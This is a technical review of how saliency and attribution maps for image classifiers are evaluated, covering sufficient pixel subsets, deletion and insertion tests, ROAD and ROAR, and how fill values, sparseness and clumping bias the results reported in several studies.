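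In fourteen scenes, including a basket of strawberries and a row of monitors, the SEAMS masks kept one or a few objects and dropped the rest. The researchers consider this correct because the masks need to keep only enough evidence for the prediction. DAVE, a gradient-based method, highlighted all the objects. Both maps can be right if one strawberry is nearly enough for the prediction and each of the others adds a little. But covering the strawberry in the SEAMS mask would remove almost all of its map, while the classifier could still recognise the other strawberries.

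The paper's averages suggest that this is common even outside such scenes. On ten ImageNet pictures, SEAMS masks for a small vision transformer kept at most 1.7% of the image on average, and the class probability was 0.93 with everything else blurred. If the model needed those pixels, removing them would drop its score close to zero almost immediately, and the deletion AUC would be roughly 0.02. The measured AUC on random ImageNet pictures was 0.26. The comparison is rough, because the pictures differ and a blurred background still contains some information, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

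In another test, the researchers kept the top 10% of pixels and estimated the others from their surroundings. The average class probability was 74% for one large vision transformer and 76% for another, compared with 56% and 59% for the next best method. This is good evidence that a tenth of the picture is often nearly enough for the models to classify it. The test did not measure how they would perform on the other nine-tenths.

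The masks also depend on the network. Two masks from repeated runs on the same network shared about 0.6 of their combined area. The figure was only 0.13 between masks from the small vision transformer and those from a convolutional network, ConvNeXt-Tiny. Largely different parts of the same picture can therefore provide enough evidence for different networks.

### Erasing the top regions and recomputing the map

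Recomputing an attribution map after erasing its top region can reveal evidence that the first map leaves out. *Object Region Mining with Adversarial Erasing* (Wei, Feng and colleagues, 2017) used this approach to outline whole objects using only labels such as "dog". Attribution maps were a poor guide to the whole object because they marked just its most distinctive parts. The researchers located the first region, erased it from the picture and made the network find another. They repeated these steps and combined the regions into a fuller outline.

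In this procedure the map moves from *a* to *b*, as in the max example. But the aim was to find the whole object, so the later regions show only that the picture contained more usable evidence. To show that the original classifier had spare evidence, we would also need to measure its score after each erasure without changing the network.

The number of useful rounds varies from object to object. A method that always runs the same number can stop before it has found all the evidence, or continue after it has erased the object and mark the surroundings instead. *Multi-Miner* (2020) criticises earlier erasing methods for using a fixed number of steps and lets the number differ between objects. Its regions covered the objects more fully and included less background.

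### Several sufficient sets in one picture

In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) searched for spare evidence more systematically, without changing the network. They divided each of 50,000 ImageNet pictures into 49 patches and looked for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of a VGG network's original confidence with the rest of the picture blurred or blacked out. The search started from the highest-scoring patches of an attention map, added patches one at a time and followed several promising combinations in parallel.

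For 80% of the pictures, ten patches or fewer (at most about a fifth of the area) were enough. With the same number of patches, Grad-CAM and another heatmap method succeeded on only about half. So the network often needed less of the picture than the usual heatmaps indicated.

The evidence for several separate sets of patches is weaker than the paper's title implies. The researchers report an average of almost two sets per picture when the sets can't share a patch. But their breakdown for the widest search lists 79% of pictures with one set, 15% with two and 3% with three or four, which gives an average of about 1.2. The two results therefore can't describe the same counts. By the breakdown, about 18% of pictures have spare evidence. The true share may be higher, because the search could have missed sets far from the attention map's peaks.

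Allowing two sets to share a patch raises the reported average to between three and five, but such sets protect the score less. Suppose a model needs either *A* and *B* or *A* and *C*:

$$f = \max(AB,\ AC)$$

Covering *A* leaves neither of the two sufficient sets intact. The score can survive the removal of a region only if at least one sufficient set lies entirely outside that region.

Shitole and colleagues draw the sets as a graph in which each starting point is a sufficient set and each branch shows the confidence after one more patch is removed. They tested the graphs by showing people two partly covered versions of a picture and asking which one the network would score higher. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that on pictures with several explanations, the graphs raised average accuracy from 57% to 86%. Grad-CAM and the other heatmap did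 not help significantly, and people did slightly worse with them than with no explanation, perhaps because the heatmaps drew attention to a single region. The study directly tested what people tend to assume when they see a sparse map, and on these pictures the assumption misled them.

### Tiny subsets of pixels

Sufficient sets become much smaller when they can be made of individual pixels instead of whole patches. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) started from full pictures and repeatedly masked the pixels whose loss reduced a classifier's confidence least. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they kept the last 5% of pixels.

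| Network | Full picture | Selected 5% | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

The networks were slightly more confident on the selected pixels than on the full pictures. Four people who tried to classify the same kind of subset were right 19% of the time. On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed 9% of a picture on average to reach 90% confidence. These pixels were often near the border and outside the object; for a pizza, they traced the plate and the table.

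On CIFAR-10, a faster version of the search found different subsets, more of them along the edges, that were also sufficient. Carter and colleagues explain that an image can have several equally valid subsets, which is redundancy within one model. A set of pixels can therefore be sufficient without being necessary, so finding that 5% of the picture is sufficient doesn't show that the network uses only that 5%.

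The subsets also transferred poorly between networks. One ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on them. Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on only the selected pixels. These networks were almost as accurate as networks trained on full pictures, which suggests that the search had not simply exploited quirks of one network.

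The experiment shows that the subsets contain information about the class, but some of that information may be in the pixels' positions rather than their colours, because the original network's prediction determined which pixels were kept. Schwenke and Atzmueller warn that masked pictures can leak information in this way.

Ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks, needed larger subsets than their members did. In a toy example where one network uses only *a* and another uses only *b*, their average is (*a* + *b*)/2. The ensemble therefore needs both features for full confidence, but it keeps half its score when either one is covered.

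### How much must go before the prediction changes

Sufficient sets show which parts of the input are enough for a model's prediction, while deletion tests which parts are necessary. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, treat sufficiency and necessity as separate parts of an explanation and divide a picture accordingly. They also define a complete explanation as a part of the picture that the model classifies with the same confidence as the whole. This is different from the completeness of an attribution map. Their method needs only the model's outputs and takes about six seconds per picture on a ResNet50.

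Møller and colleagues tested deletion by setting pixels to zero in the order given by a map and recording the share of the input they had to remove before the predicted class changed. The table gives averages for three maps, including their own Ra-NEM, which learns a ranking of the pixels.

| Map | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 16.8% | 21.2% |
| RISE | 24.2% | 43.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 31.3% | 53.2% |

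The network and the fill value are the same within each column, so the differences there come from the rankings. Each figure is an upper limit on the smallest share of the picture that must be occluded to change the prediction, because a better ranking might change it sooner. Ra-NEM's order changed ConvNeXt's prediction after about 21%, and the true minimum could be lower. The 53.2% for Integrated Gradients therefore doesn't mean that ConvNeXt had spare evidence throughout half of the picture.

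The comparison between the two networks also depends on the map. ConvNeXt seems more tolerant of deletion than ResNet50 by only 4 percentage points under Ra-NEM, but by 22 under Integrated Gradients. Someone who tested only Integrated Gradients could easily conclude that ConvNeXt is robust when the map had just ranked its features poorly.

The predicted class can also change without the original class's score collapsing. If "dog" falls from 0.90 to 0.40 while "wolf" rises to 0.45, the prediction changes although much of the evidence for "dog" remains. Zeroing pixels may itself cause some of the changes, which would make the networks look more dependent on the removed evidence than they are.

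Very different results can produce the same average. The 16.8% for ResNet50 could mean that most predictions changed after about a sixth of the input was removed. It could also mean that the prediction changed after 5% was removed in four out of five pictures, and only after 64% in the rest. In that case, the model would depend on a few small regions in most pictures and have a great deal of spare evidence in the others.

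## Experiments that change a map's sparseness

Most of the comparisons so far used each map as its method produced it, so a sparser map also came from a different calculation. A more direct experiment changes the map and keeps the network, photographs and deletion test the same. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024) tried this in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, after comparing eight attribution methods on photographs from the ImageNet validation set.

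They tested two networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16, and always explained the score for the correct class, even when the network had predicted another one. They set negative scores to zero and rescaled every map to between 0 and 1. They introduced two of the eight methods, AdaSISE and TAME. AdaSISE is related to RISE but uses the network's own feature maps as masks, and TAME trains a small attention network to combine feature maps. The table gives the results for ResNet-50. ROAD is a version of the deletion test that estimates each removed pixel from its neighbours. Lower values are better for deletion and ROAD, and higher values are better for insertion.

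| Method | Deletion AUC | Insertion AUC | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.059 | 0.500 | 0.292 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.071 | 0.603 | 0.199 |
| Sliding occlusion | 0.088 | 0.501 | 0.238 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.101 | 0.387 | 0.447 |
| AdaSISE | 0.129 | 0.635 | 0.166 |
| RISE | 0.134 | 0.642 | 0.170 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.169 | 0.616 | 0.201 |
| TAME | 0.176 | 0.611 | 0.206 |

The four methods that did best on deletion did worst on insertion, and the same split appeared on VGG16. The conflict is partial, because relevance propagation came second on deletion and was only 0.04 behind RISE on insertion.

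The two tests used different fill values. The paper's text gives the mean colour for both, but its main insertion scores match those its supplement lists for a blurred starting picture. This difference does not explain the split, because the coarse maps still score higher on insertion when both tests use the mean colour (0.497 for RISE, 0.230 for Integrated Gradients).

Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad have the two worst ROAD scores in the table, although the text also places the gradient methods among the better performers on ROAD. The ROAD ranking of the eight methods is almost the same as the insertion ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Its correlation with the ordinary deletion ranking is −0.33.

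Vandersmissen and Oramas suspected that sparseness caused the split. Their plot of score values shows that gradient maps consist mostly of very low scores, while RISE and Grad-CAM maps have many intermediate ones. They contrast "sparse" maps with "coarse" ones, although a map can be both.

### Blurring the maps

To test their suspicion, they blurred the Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps and repeated the measurements.

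| Network | Map | Deletion AUC | Insertion AUC | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients | 0.059 → 0.134 | 0.500 → 0.550 | 0.292 → 0.213 |
| ResNet-50 | SmoothGrad | 0.101 → 0.109 | 0.387 → 0.565 | 0.447 → 0.185 |
| VGG16 | Integrated Gradients | 0.033 → 0.094 | 0.401 → 0.473 | 0.202 → 0.155 |
| VGG16 | SmoothGrad | 0.061 → 0.084 | 0.286 → 0.488 | 0.136 → 0.141 |

Blurring made every deletion score worse and every insertion score better. ROAD improved in three of the four rows. The exception may be a misprint, since the same table gives RISE a ROAD score of 0.367 on VGG16, far worse than its 0.170 on ResNet-50. If the RISE and SmoothGrad scores were swapped, blurring improved SmoothGrad's score from 0.367 to 0.141.

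The experiment shows that blurring a finished map can change its scores as much as switching to another method. On ResNet-50, blurring moved the deletion score of Integrated Gradients from 0.059, the best of the eight, to 0.134, the same as RISE. The network did not change, so the difference cannot come from how concentrated the model's evidence is.

The experiment does not isolate sparseness, however, because blurring also changes the ranking. Take a row of seven pixels with these scores:

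0, 0.9, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5

Replace each score with the average of the pixel and its two neighbours, counting anything beyond the ends as zero:

0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.17, 0.33, 0.50, 0.33

The Gini index falls from 0.50 to 0.14. But the pixel that had ranked first is now tied for fourth with two neighbours that previously had no attribution, and the middle pixel of the group of three now ranks first.

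Gomez and colleagues showed that deletion and insertion curves depend only on the order of the scores. Blurring a map must therefore affect these curves only by changing that order, not by making the map less sparse.

Averaging each pixel's score with its neighbours' scores changes the order in which pixels are removed, which can matter for two reasons. The averaging removes random errors in the scores of single pixels, which should improve the ranking. It also makes the test remove pixels in clumps instead of scattered over the picture, and a network may react differently to clumped and scattered holes even if neither map contains any information about the network.

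### The same scores, clumped or scattered

Muzellec and colleagues ran a control experiment that separates clumping from sparseness. They placed a smooth blob at a random position in an empty map, then made a second map by scattering the blob's pixels over the whole picture. The two maps contain the same scores, so they have the same Gini index, and neither depends on the network. The averages below come from 1,000 maps of each kind, with the plain gradient for comparison.

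| Map | Deletion AUC | Insertion AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random, clumped | 0.205 | 0.187 |
| Random, scattered | 0.138 | 0.179 |
| Plain gradient | 0.127 | 0.316 |

Scattering alone lowered the deletion AUC by a third. On deletion, the plain gradient scores much better than a clumped random map but only 0.011 better than a scattered one. The gradient does contain information about the network, since it easily beats both random maps on insertion, but its deletion score barely reflects this.

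Muzellec and colleagues see no bias in this table because they look at insertion minus deletion, which is −0.018 for the clumped maps and 0.041 for the scattered ones. The 0.059 difference is not negligible, because it is at least as large as some of the improvements they report for their own method.

Blurring raised the deletion AUC of Integrated Gradients by 0.075 on ResNet-50, and in the control, clumping raised that of a random map by 0.067. Clumping could therefore account for most of the rise from blurring, although the set-ups differ. It cannot easily account for the better insertion scores after blurring, because clumped and scattered random maps scored about equally well on insertion. Either blurring improved the ranking, or clumps improve insertion scores only when they are in the right place, which random clumps seldom are.

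Average drop, another measure in the study by Vandersmissen and Oramas, does respond directly to sparseness. It is the percentage of the class score that the network loses when the picture is multiplied by the map. A sparse map suppresses nearly the whole picture, so the loss was 97% for Integrated Gradients, compared with 15% for Grad-CAM. Blurring the Integrated Gradients maps reduced the loss to 45%.

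They then repeated the test with binary maps that kept only the top half of the pixels. All such maps have a Gini index of 0.5, apart from complications with pixels tied at zero. The loss was still 71% for Integrated Gradients and 22% for Grad-CAM. Making the maps about equally sparse therefore reduced the gap from 82 percentage points to 49. The remaining gap must come from which pixels the maps keep and how those pixels are arranged.

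### Single pixels and 9 × 9 neighbourhoods

A researcher can also make the deletion test coarser instead of blurring the map. Vandersmissen and Oramas compared removing one pixel at a time with removing a 9 × 9 square around the highest-scoring remaining pixel. Both tests use the same maps, so the maps' sparseness cannot explain any difference between the results. Both also use ResNet-50 and replace removed pixels with the mean colour.

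| Method | Deletion: pixels | Deletion: squares | Insertion: pixels | Insertion: squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.059 | 0.085 | 0.230 | 0.259 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.101 | 0.077 | 0.160 | 0.261 |
| Sliding occlusion | 0.088 | 0.102 | 0.207 | 0.254 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.071 | 0.075 | 0.425 | 0.380 |
| RISE | 0.134 | 0.141 | 0.497 | 0.522 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.169 | 0.172 | 0.497 | 0.508 |

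Removing squares instead of single pixels hardly changes the results for coarse maps, because the neighbours of a high-scoring pixel also score highly and would have been removed soon anyway. Integrated Gradients' lead over RISE on deletion shrinks from 0.075 to 0.056. About three-quarters of the lead remains, so the removal of isolated pixels explains only part of it. The squares are not a complete control, because a map with peaks all over the picture still produces scattered holes, only larger ones.

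The supplement describes SmoothGrad, like Integrated Gradients, as slightly worse under region deletion, but SmoothGrad's score in the supplement's own results improves from 0.101 to 0.077. Its score also improves on VGG16 with the same fill. This may be because SmoothGrad finds the right neighbourhoods but ranks the pixels within them poorly. That would also fit the blurring experiment, where its deletion score barely changed and its insertion score rose by 0.178.

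Losing pixel-level detail may hurt Integrated Gradients more. If its reference input was the mean colour, which was also the fill value, then replacing a pixel with a high attribution changes it in the direction that should, according to the method, lower the model's score. Vandersmissen and Oramas similarly compare removing high-gradient pixels to an adversarial attack. Blurring the map or removing whole squares means that other pixels are replaced too, and replacing those may have no effect on the score or even raise it.

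Sliding occlusion is a counterexample to any explanation based on scattering alone. Its maps come from moving a whole window, so they are not pixel noise, but it did better than RISE on deletion with both pixels and squares. Muzellec and colleagues note that occlusion's aim matches the deletion test's, since both measure what happens when part of an otherwise intact image is removed.

### Could image confidence explain the conflict?

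Vandersmissen and Oramas also measured how well insertion and deletion agree across photographs. For each method, they ranked the photographs by each score and correlated the two rankings, with the scores aligned so that a positive correlation means agreement. The correlations were between −0.64 and −0.72, from which they conclude that the two tests use opposite criteria for a good explanation.

Differences in confidence could produce the same numbers. Suppose a map is equally good for three photographs, and the class score follows the same curve for each, scaled to the intact score *q*. Let the insertion AUC be 0.8*q* and the deletion AUC 0.2*q*.

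| Intact score *q* | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The map is the same in every row, but the photograph with the best insertion score has the worst deletion score, and the aligned correlation is −1. Confidence in the correct class must have varied widely in the study, since the researchers explained that class for every validation photograph and ResNet-50 classifies only 75.6% of them correctly.

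Several of their results fit this account. The correlation is nearly the same for all eight methods, sparse or coarse. Average drop, which divides by the intact score, correlates only weakly with insertion and deletion (between −0.35 and 0.32), although it also differs from them in other ways.

Across photographs, a good ROAD score goes with a good deletion score (correlations of 0.70 to 0.93) and a bad insertion score (−0.67 to −0.90). Across methods, ROAD agrees with insertion and not with deletion. If the tests really conflicted, ROAD would not normally agree with deletion in one comparison and insertion in the other. Differences in the model's confidence would produce the pattern across photographs, because a high score on the intact photograph raises the areas under all three curves.

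It cannot explain the split between the eight methods, because all eight were applied to the same photographs. Blurring also changed the scores when the photographs stayed the same. The study therefore shows that deletion and insertion favour different maps, but the correlations across photographs are poor evidence for this.

The distinction matters for one of the paper's recommendations. ROAD is slow, and Vandersmissen and Oramas suggest weighing it against deletion with a blurred fill, a faster test that correlates strongly with ROAD. But across the eight methods on ResNet-50, the rank correlation between the two tests is −0.43. Someone who chose a method with the faster test would pick Integrated Gradients, which ranks seventh on ROAD.

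Researchers can try to avoid the problem by dividing each area by the intact score, or by comparing each map with a random map of the same photograph. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of pruned vision transformers, does both on 2,000 photographs. Distillation, which trains a network to imitate another one's outputs, raised the advantage over a random map by 0.05 in insertion AUC with 70% of the weights removed and by 0.03 with 90% removed. But in both cases, insertion AUC divided by confidence was lower than for the unpruned network. The advantage over a random map still depends on confidence because it is a difference between raw areas, so a more confident network can have a larger advantage without having better maps.

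### Filtering the gradient

Muzellec and colleagues developed FORGrad, which removes noise more selectively than blurring a finished map. It filters the gradient before the attribution method uses it, splitting the gradient into patterns ranging from broad to fine and discarding those finer than a cut-off. Integrated Gradients multiplies by pixel values after this filtering, so fine detail from the photograph can still enter its map.

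For each network and method, they chose the cut-off that gave the highest faithfulness (insertion AUC minus deletion AUC) on 1,280 photographs, then tested it on 1,280 others. On ResNet50, faithfulness rose from 0.18 to 0.28 for the plain gradient, from 0.24 to 0.31 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad. It fell from 0.36 to 0.35 for VarGrad, which maps how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of the picture. RISE still scored higher than all of them, at 0.41.

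The researchers tuned the filter on the same measure, so these gains show that some smoothing improves the score, but they are weaker evidence that the maps became more accurate. The combined score also doesn't show whether insertion or deletion improved. A statistical analysis over all methods found strong evidence of a change in insertion, with the data about 11 times as likely if filtering had an effect as if it had none. For deletion, the ratio was only 1.8. Smoothing seems to help mainly on insertion, as it did when Vandersmissen and Oramas blurred their maps.

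*Smooth Deep Saliency* suggests the same conclusion. It computed DeepLIFT maps in the hidden layers of a surrogate network with smoother, bilinear downsampling. Averaged over several ImageNet networks and layers, the insertion score was 2% higher (better) than with the original networks, but the deletion score was also 12% higher (worse).

In October 2026, Møller and colleagues retested FORGrad on 1,000 photographs and found smaller gains, shown in the first two columns.

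| Method | Reported without FORGrad | With FORGrad | ResNet50 score listed elsewhere in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.374 | 0.407 | 0.397 |
| Grad-SHAP (a relative of Integrated Gradients) | 0.343 | 0.354 | 0.389 |
| Plain gradient | 0.294 | 0.308 | 0.396 |

The paper labels this as a comparison on ResNet50, but the unfiltered scores are averages over four networks. The ResNet50 scores are in the last column of its detailed results. If the filtered scores are for ResNet50, FORGrad improved Integrated Gradients' score by only 0.01 and worsened the scores of the other two methods. If they are also averages over four networks, it improved all three slightly. The retest therefore doesn't show how much FORGrad improves these maps, or even whether it improves them on ResNet50.

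The same paper shows that the advantage of coarse maps depends on the network. RISE has higher faithfulness than Integrated Gradients on ResNet50 and VGG16, the two architectures that Vandersmissen and Oramas studied, but lower faithfulness on ConvNeXt (0.253 against 0.332) and on a vision transformer (0.336 against 0.456). Møller and colleagues suggest that smooth masks suit older convolutional networks but not networks that first cut the picture into patches. Muzellec and colleagues likewise found that filtering helped less on a vision transformer, which has no max-pooling. So the finding that blurring improves insertion may not carry over to such networks.

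### The sparsest of four coarse maps

Integrated Gradients and RISE differ in both sparseness and resolution. The *NObSP* study of September 2026 compares Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM and its own NObSP-CAM, which all build their maps from the same small grid, so the maps differ in sparseness but not in resolution.

The study measures sparseness on a scale where 0 is an even map and values near 1 mean a single peak. Eigen-CAM produced the sparsest maps in every comparison. With a ResNet-18 network on the small photographs of TinyImageNet, for instance, its maps scored 0.70 and Grad-CAM's scored 0.40.

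Its deletion test ranks square patches by their average attribution, masks them in ten steps and measures the area of the drop in the class score. A higher value is therefore better, unlike in the usual deletion AUC. Over 24 combinations of network and image collection, each with about 200 pictures, the average scores were 0.606 for Grad-CAM, 0.597 for Grad-CAM++, 0.594 for NObSP-CAM and 0.572 for Eigen-CAM. Eigen-CAM had the lowest score outright in 20 of the 24 combinations.

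This is the reverse of the ResNet-50 results, where the methods with mostly low scores did best on deletion. Among maps of equal resolution, the sparsest usually did worst, so sparseness is less likely to explain Integrated Gradients' low deletion AUC. But this comparison is also flawed, because Eigen-CAM ignores the class and its peak may therefore be in the wrong place.

The two exceptions to the pattern are ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. In both, Eigen-CAM had the best deletion score of the four methods. It scored 0.647 on CIFAR-10, where Grad-CAM scored 0.629, but 0.632 on TinyImageNet, where Grad-CAM scored 0.718. Eigen-CAM's maps were much sparser than Grad-CAM's on both CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, so we could not have predicted from the difference in sparseness which method would score better.

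## How the fill value can exaggerate the drop

The comparisons so far have mostly changed the map and kept the fill value the same. But the fill can lower a class's probability by itself, even when the covered pixels carried hardly any evidence. This can happen because the probability depends on the raw scores of all the classes. Suppose a network gives a photograph raw scores of 5 for "dog" and 1 for "crossword puzzle", with negligible scores for the other classes, so the probability of "dog" is 98%. If a scatter of black squares raises "crossword puzzle" to 8 and leaves "dog" at 5, the probability of "dog" falls to 5%, although the network has lost no evidence for the dog.

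The arrangement of the covered pixels also matters. Convolutional networks detect edges in their early layers, and a black pixel in a smooth patch of sky has an edge on all four sides. A hundred black pixels that don't touch have 400 such edges, while the same hundred in a 10 × 10 square have only 40. Ordinary photographs rarely contain hundreds of isolated black dots, so training on them doesn't teach a network to ignore the dots. An image with these dots is out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs from the training data. If a map's highest scores are on scattered single pixels, a deletion test produces such images from its first steps.

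### How networks respond to masked pictures

Gomez and colleagues used UMAP to plot how a ResNet50 trained on bird photographs internally represents 100 pictures at different stages of masking, alongside 500 unaltered ones. UMAP projects high-dimensional data onto a plane and tries to keep similar items together. With 40% of a picture masked, its point was already far from those of the unaltered pictures. As masking continued, the points converged on that of the all-black picture. The points for blurred pictures also moved away from the unaltered ones, but less.

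Distances in a UMAP plot are only a rough guide, and the black areas may not be the only cause of the drift. Gomez and colleagues suggest that classifiers expect every picture to contain an object. If so, a picture with the bird perfectly erased would also be unusual to them.

The network's predictions are more direct evidence. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16 × 16 patches of ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50 that had recognised a flatworm then mistook it for a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, whether they covered the most relevant patches, the least relevant or a random selection. When they covered a random half of each photograph, the predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. They call this missingness bias.

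Over many photographs, the predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. This undermines the deletion test, because the top patches in almost any ranking will seem important. Jain and colleagues showed this with LIME, which scores regions by fitting a simple model to the network's predictions on many partly covered pictures. They removed the top-ranked patches according to the ResNet's own LIME map, the maps of two other networks and a random ranking. The predictions changed at about the same rate with all four rankings.

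In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, and a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures with the same damage reached 63.53%. The damaged pictures therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network could not use it. The fill colour may not account for all of the 63-point gap between the original and new networks, since the new ones may have learned to use cues that the original ignored.

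### Rankings that change with the fill

*Back to the Baseline* tested more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet50, using eleven fills that included constant colours, noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled image frequencies. Deletion rankings changed so much between fills that someone could pick a fill to favour a particular method. Insertion rankings were much more stable. Rankings by insertion AUC minus deletion AUC also depended on the fill.

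The paper shows that the fill can determine the best method even for a linear model:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Replacing feature *i* with zero lowers the score by *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, so removing the features with the largest products first gives the lowest deletion curve. Gradient times input computes these products, and Integrated Gradients with a zero reference, RISE and sliding occlusion rank the features in the same order. All four methods therefore give the lowest deletion curve when the fill value is zero.

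If the fill instead adds random noise *ξ* to the feature, the score changes by *w*ᵢ*ξ*, whatever the feature's original value. According to the paper's second proposition, Saliency (the plain gradient) and SmoothGrad are then optimal because both return the weights. However, the noise in the proposition is between 0 and 1, which raises every value, so removing the feature with the largest positive weight first would raise the score the most. The proposition holds if the noise lowers the values on average.

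For *f* = 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 4, the intact score is 7. Saliency gives the features 3 and 1 and ranks *x*₁ higher, while gradient times input gives them 3 and 4 and ranks *x*₂ higher. The table shows the average score after zero, one and two features are occluded.

| Fill | Feature 1 first | Feature 2 first | Lower curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 7, 4, 0 | 7, 3, 0 | Feature 2 first |
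| Noise that subtracts 0.5 on average | 7, 5.5, 5 | 7, 6.5, 5 | Feature 1 first |
| Noise that adds 0.5 on average | 7, 8.5, 9 | 7, 7.5, 9 | Feature 2 first |

Gradient times input ranks the features better than Saliency with a zero fill and with the noise as the paper defines it. Saliency ranks them better when the noise lowers the values.

The two fills give different results because they measure different things. A zero fill shows what happens when a feature is removed, while noise shows what happens when it changes by about as much as the other features. Unfamiliar inputs cannot explain the difference, because a linear model applies the same weights to every input. Even if a fill produced perfectly natural pictures, we would still have to choose which effect to measure.

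### Where the curves earn their area

The researchers also measured how far the pictures were from the training data at each step, using the distance to the nearest training picture in the network's second-to-last layer. For deletion, 80% of the area came from the early steps, while the pictures were still close to the training data, but for insertion, 80% came from pictures that were far from it.

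They use this to explain why insertion rankings are more stable. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of fill, so a method scores well if it quickly brings the image back to something like the network's training data, whatever the fill. They therefore distrust this stability and think deletion could be reliable with a fill that removes information well.

This finding is a reasonable answer to the worry that heavily masked pictures dominate the deletion AUC, but a weaker one to the claim that early drops are artefacts, because most of the area under a curve accumulates before the score drops. Suppose the fill alone lowers the score from 0.90 to zero in a straight line over the first 10% of the pixels, regardless of which pixels are covered. Then 80% of the area accumulates by the time 5.5% of the pixels are covered, while the pictures are still nearly intact, even though the whole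 drop is an artefact.

A better test is to compare the drop with the drop from a random map. In the control experiment by Muzellec and colleagues, the plain gradient barely beat scattered random pixels on deletion, so deleting almost any scattered pixels would have caused most of its early drop.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). It computes a map for every training and test picture, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the mean colour and trains a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures. The new network can learn that the mean colour carries no information, so a drop in accuracy should reflect the evidence removed. In their experiments, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients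 did much better.

Retraining takes a lot of computing time. Testing 18 methods at five levels of removal on three photo datasets, with five networks trained for each combination, takes 1,350 training runs.

ROAR also tests a different network from the one the map explains. Hooker and colleagues illustrated their method with artificial data in which four of 16 features carry the signal and the features share a source of noise. They used the worst possible ranking, which removes the 12 features without signal first. The original model's accuracy fell quickly, while retrained models lost nothing until all 12 were gone. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly gives a bad ranking a good score. But a linear model can use the extra features to cancel the shared noise, in which case the original model did depend on them.

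Redundant evidence causes a similar problem. In the film review that says both "great" and "liked", a retrained model can learn to rely on "liked". Removing "great" then doesn't hurt its prediction, even if the original model relied on "great" alone. ROAR therefore measures how much useful information is left in the data, which may differ from how much the original model can use.

A retrained network can even learn from the shape or position of the holes. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a task where the network must classify an object as being on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, ROAR removes it, and the new network gets the answer from the position of the hole. Its accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score. They also trained a network on only the masks for CIFAR-10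 photographs. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one trained on the full pictures.

### Filling holes from the surrounding pixels

To hide the holes, Rong and colleagues estimate each missing pixel from its eight neighbours:

$$x_{\text{missing}} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{\text{4 sides}} x + \frac{1}{12}\sum_{\text{4 corners}} x$$

If the four side neighbours have a brightness of 0.6 and the four corner neighbours 0.3, the estimate is 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, their equations depend on each other, and the software solves them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't identify the filled pixels by their exact averages. The ROAD test (RemOve And Debias) uses this fill without retraining the network.

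The new fill made the results much more consistent. With a constant fill, the ranking of eight attribution methods when the most relevant pixels were removed first had almost no relation to the ranking when the least relevant were removed first (a rank correlation of 0.01). With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.58. Retraining also no longer changed the rankings much, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 between the results with and without it. Testing one method took 33 seconds, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

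Papers still differ in how they fill occluded pixels. *What Pixels Are Enough?* reports ROAD alongside a test that fills them with the mean colour, while Møller and colleagues follow the older convention of using zero for deletion and blur for insertion.

ROAD is also biased. It can almost restore isolated pixels from their neighbours, which are usually similar, but not the middle of a large hole, which has no intact pixels nearby. ROAD can therefore understate the effect of removing the top pixels of a scattered map, whereas filling them with black can exaggerate it. This may partly explain why Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had poor ROAD scores before Vandersmissen and Oramas blurred the maps.

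Retraining does not remove the bias toward large holes. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared removing random single pixels with removing one random rectangle of the same total area. Neither choice uses information about the network. The table gives the accuracy of networks retrained on the resulting bird photographs. ROAR treats lower accuracy as a sign of better attribution.

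| Share removed | Random pixels | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
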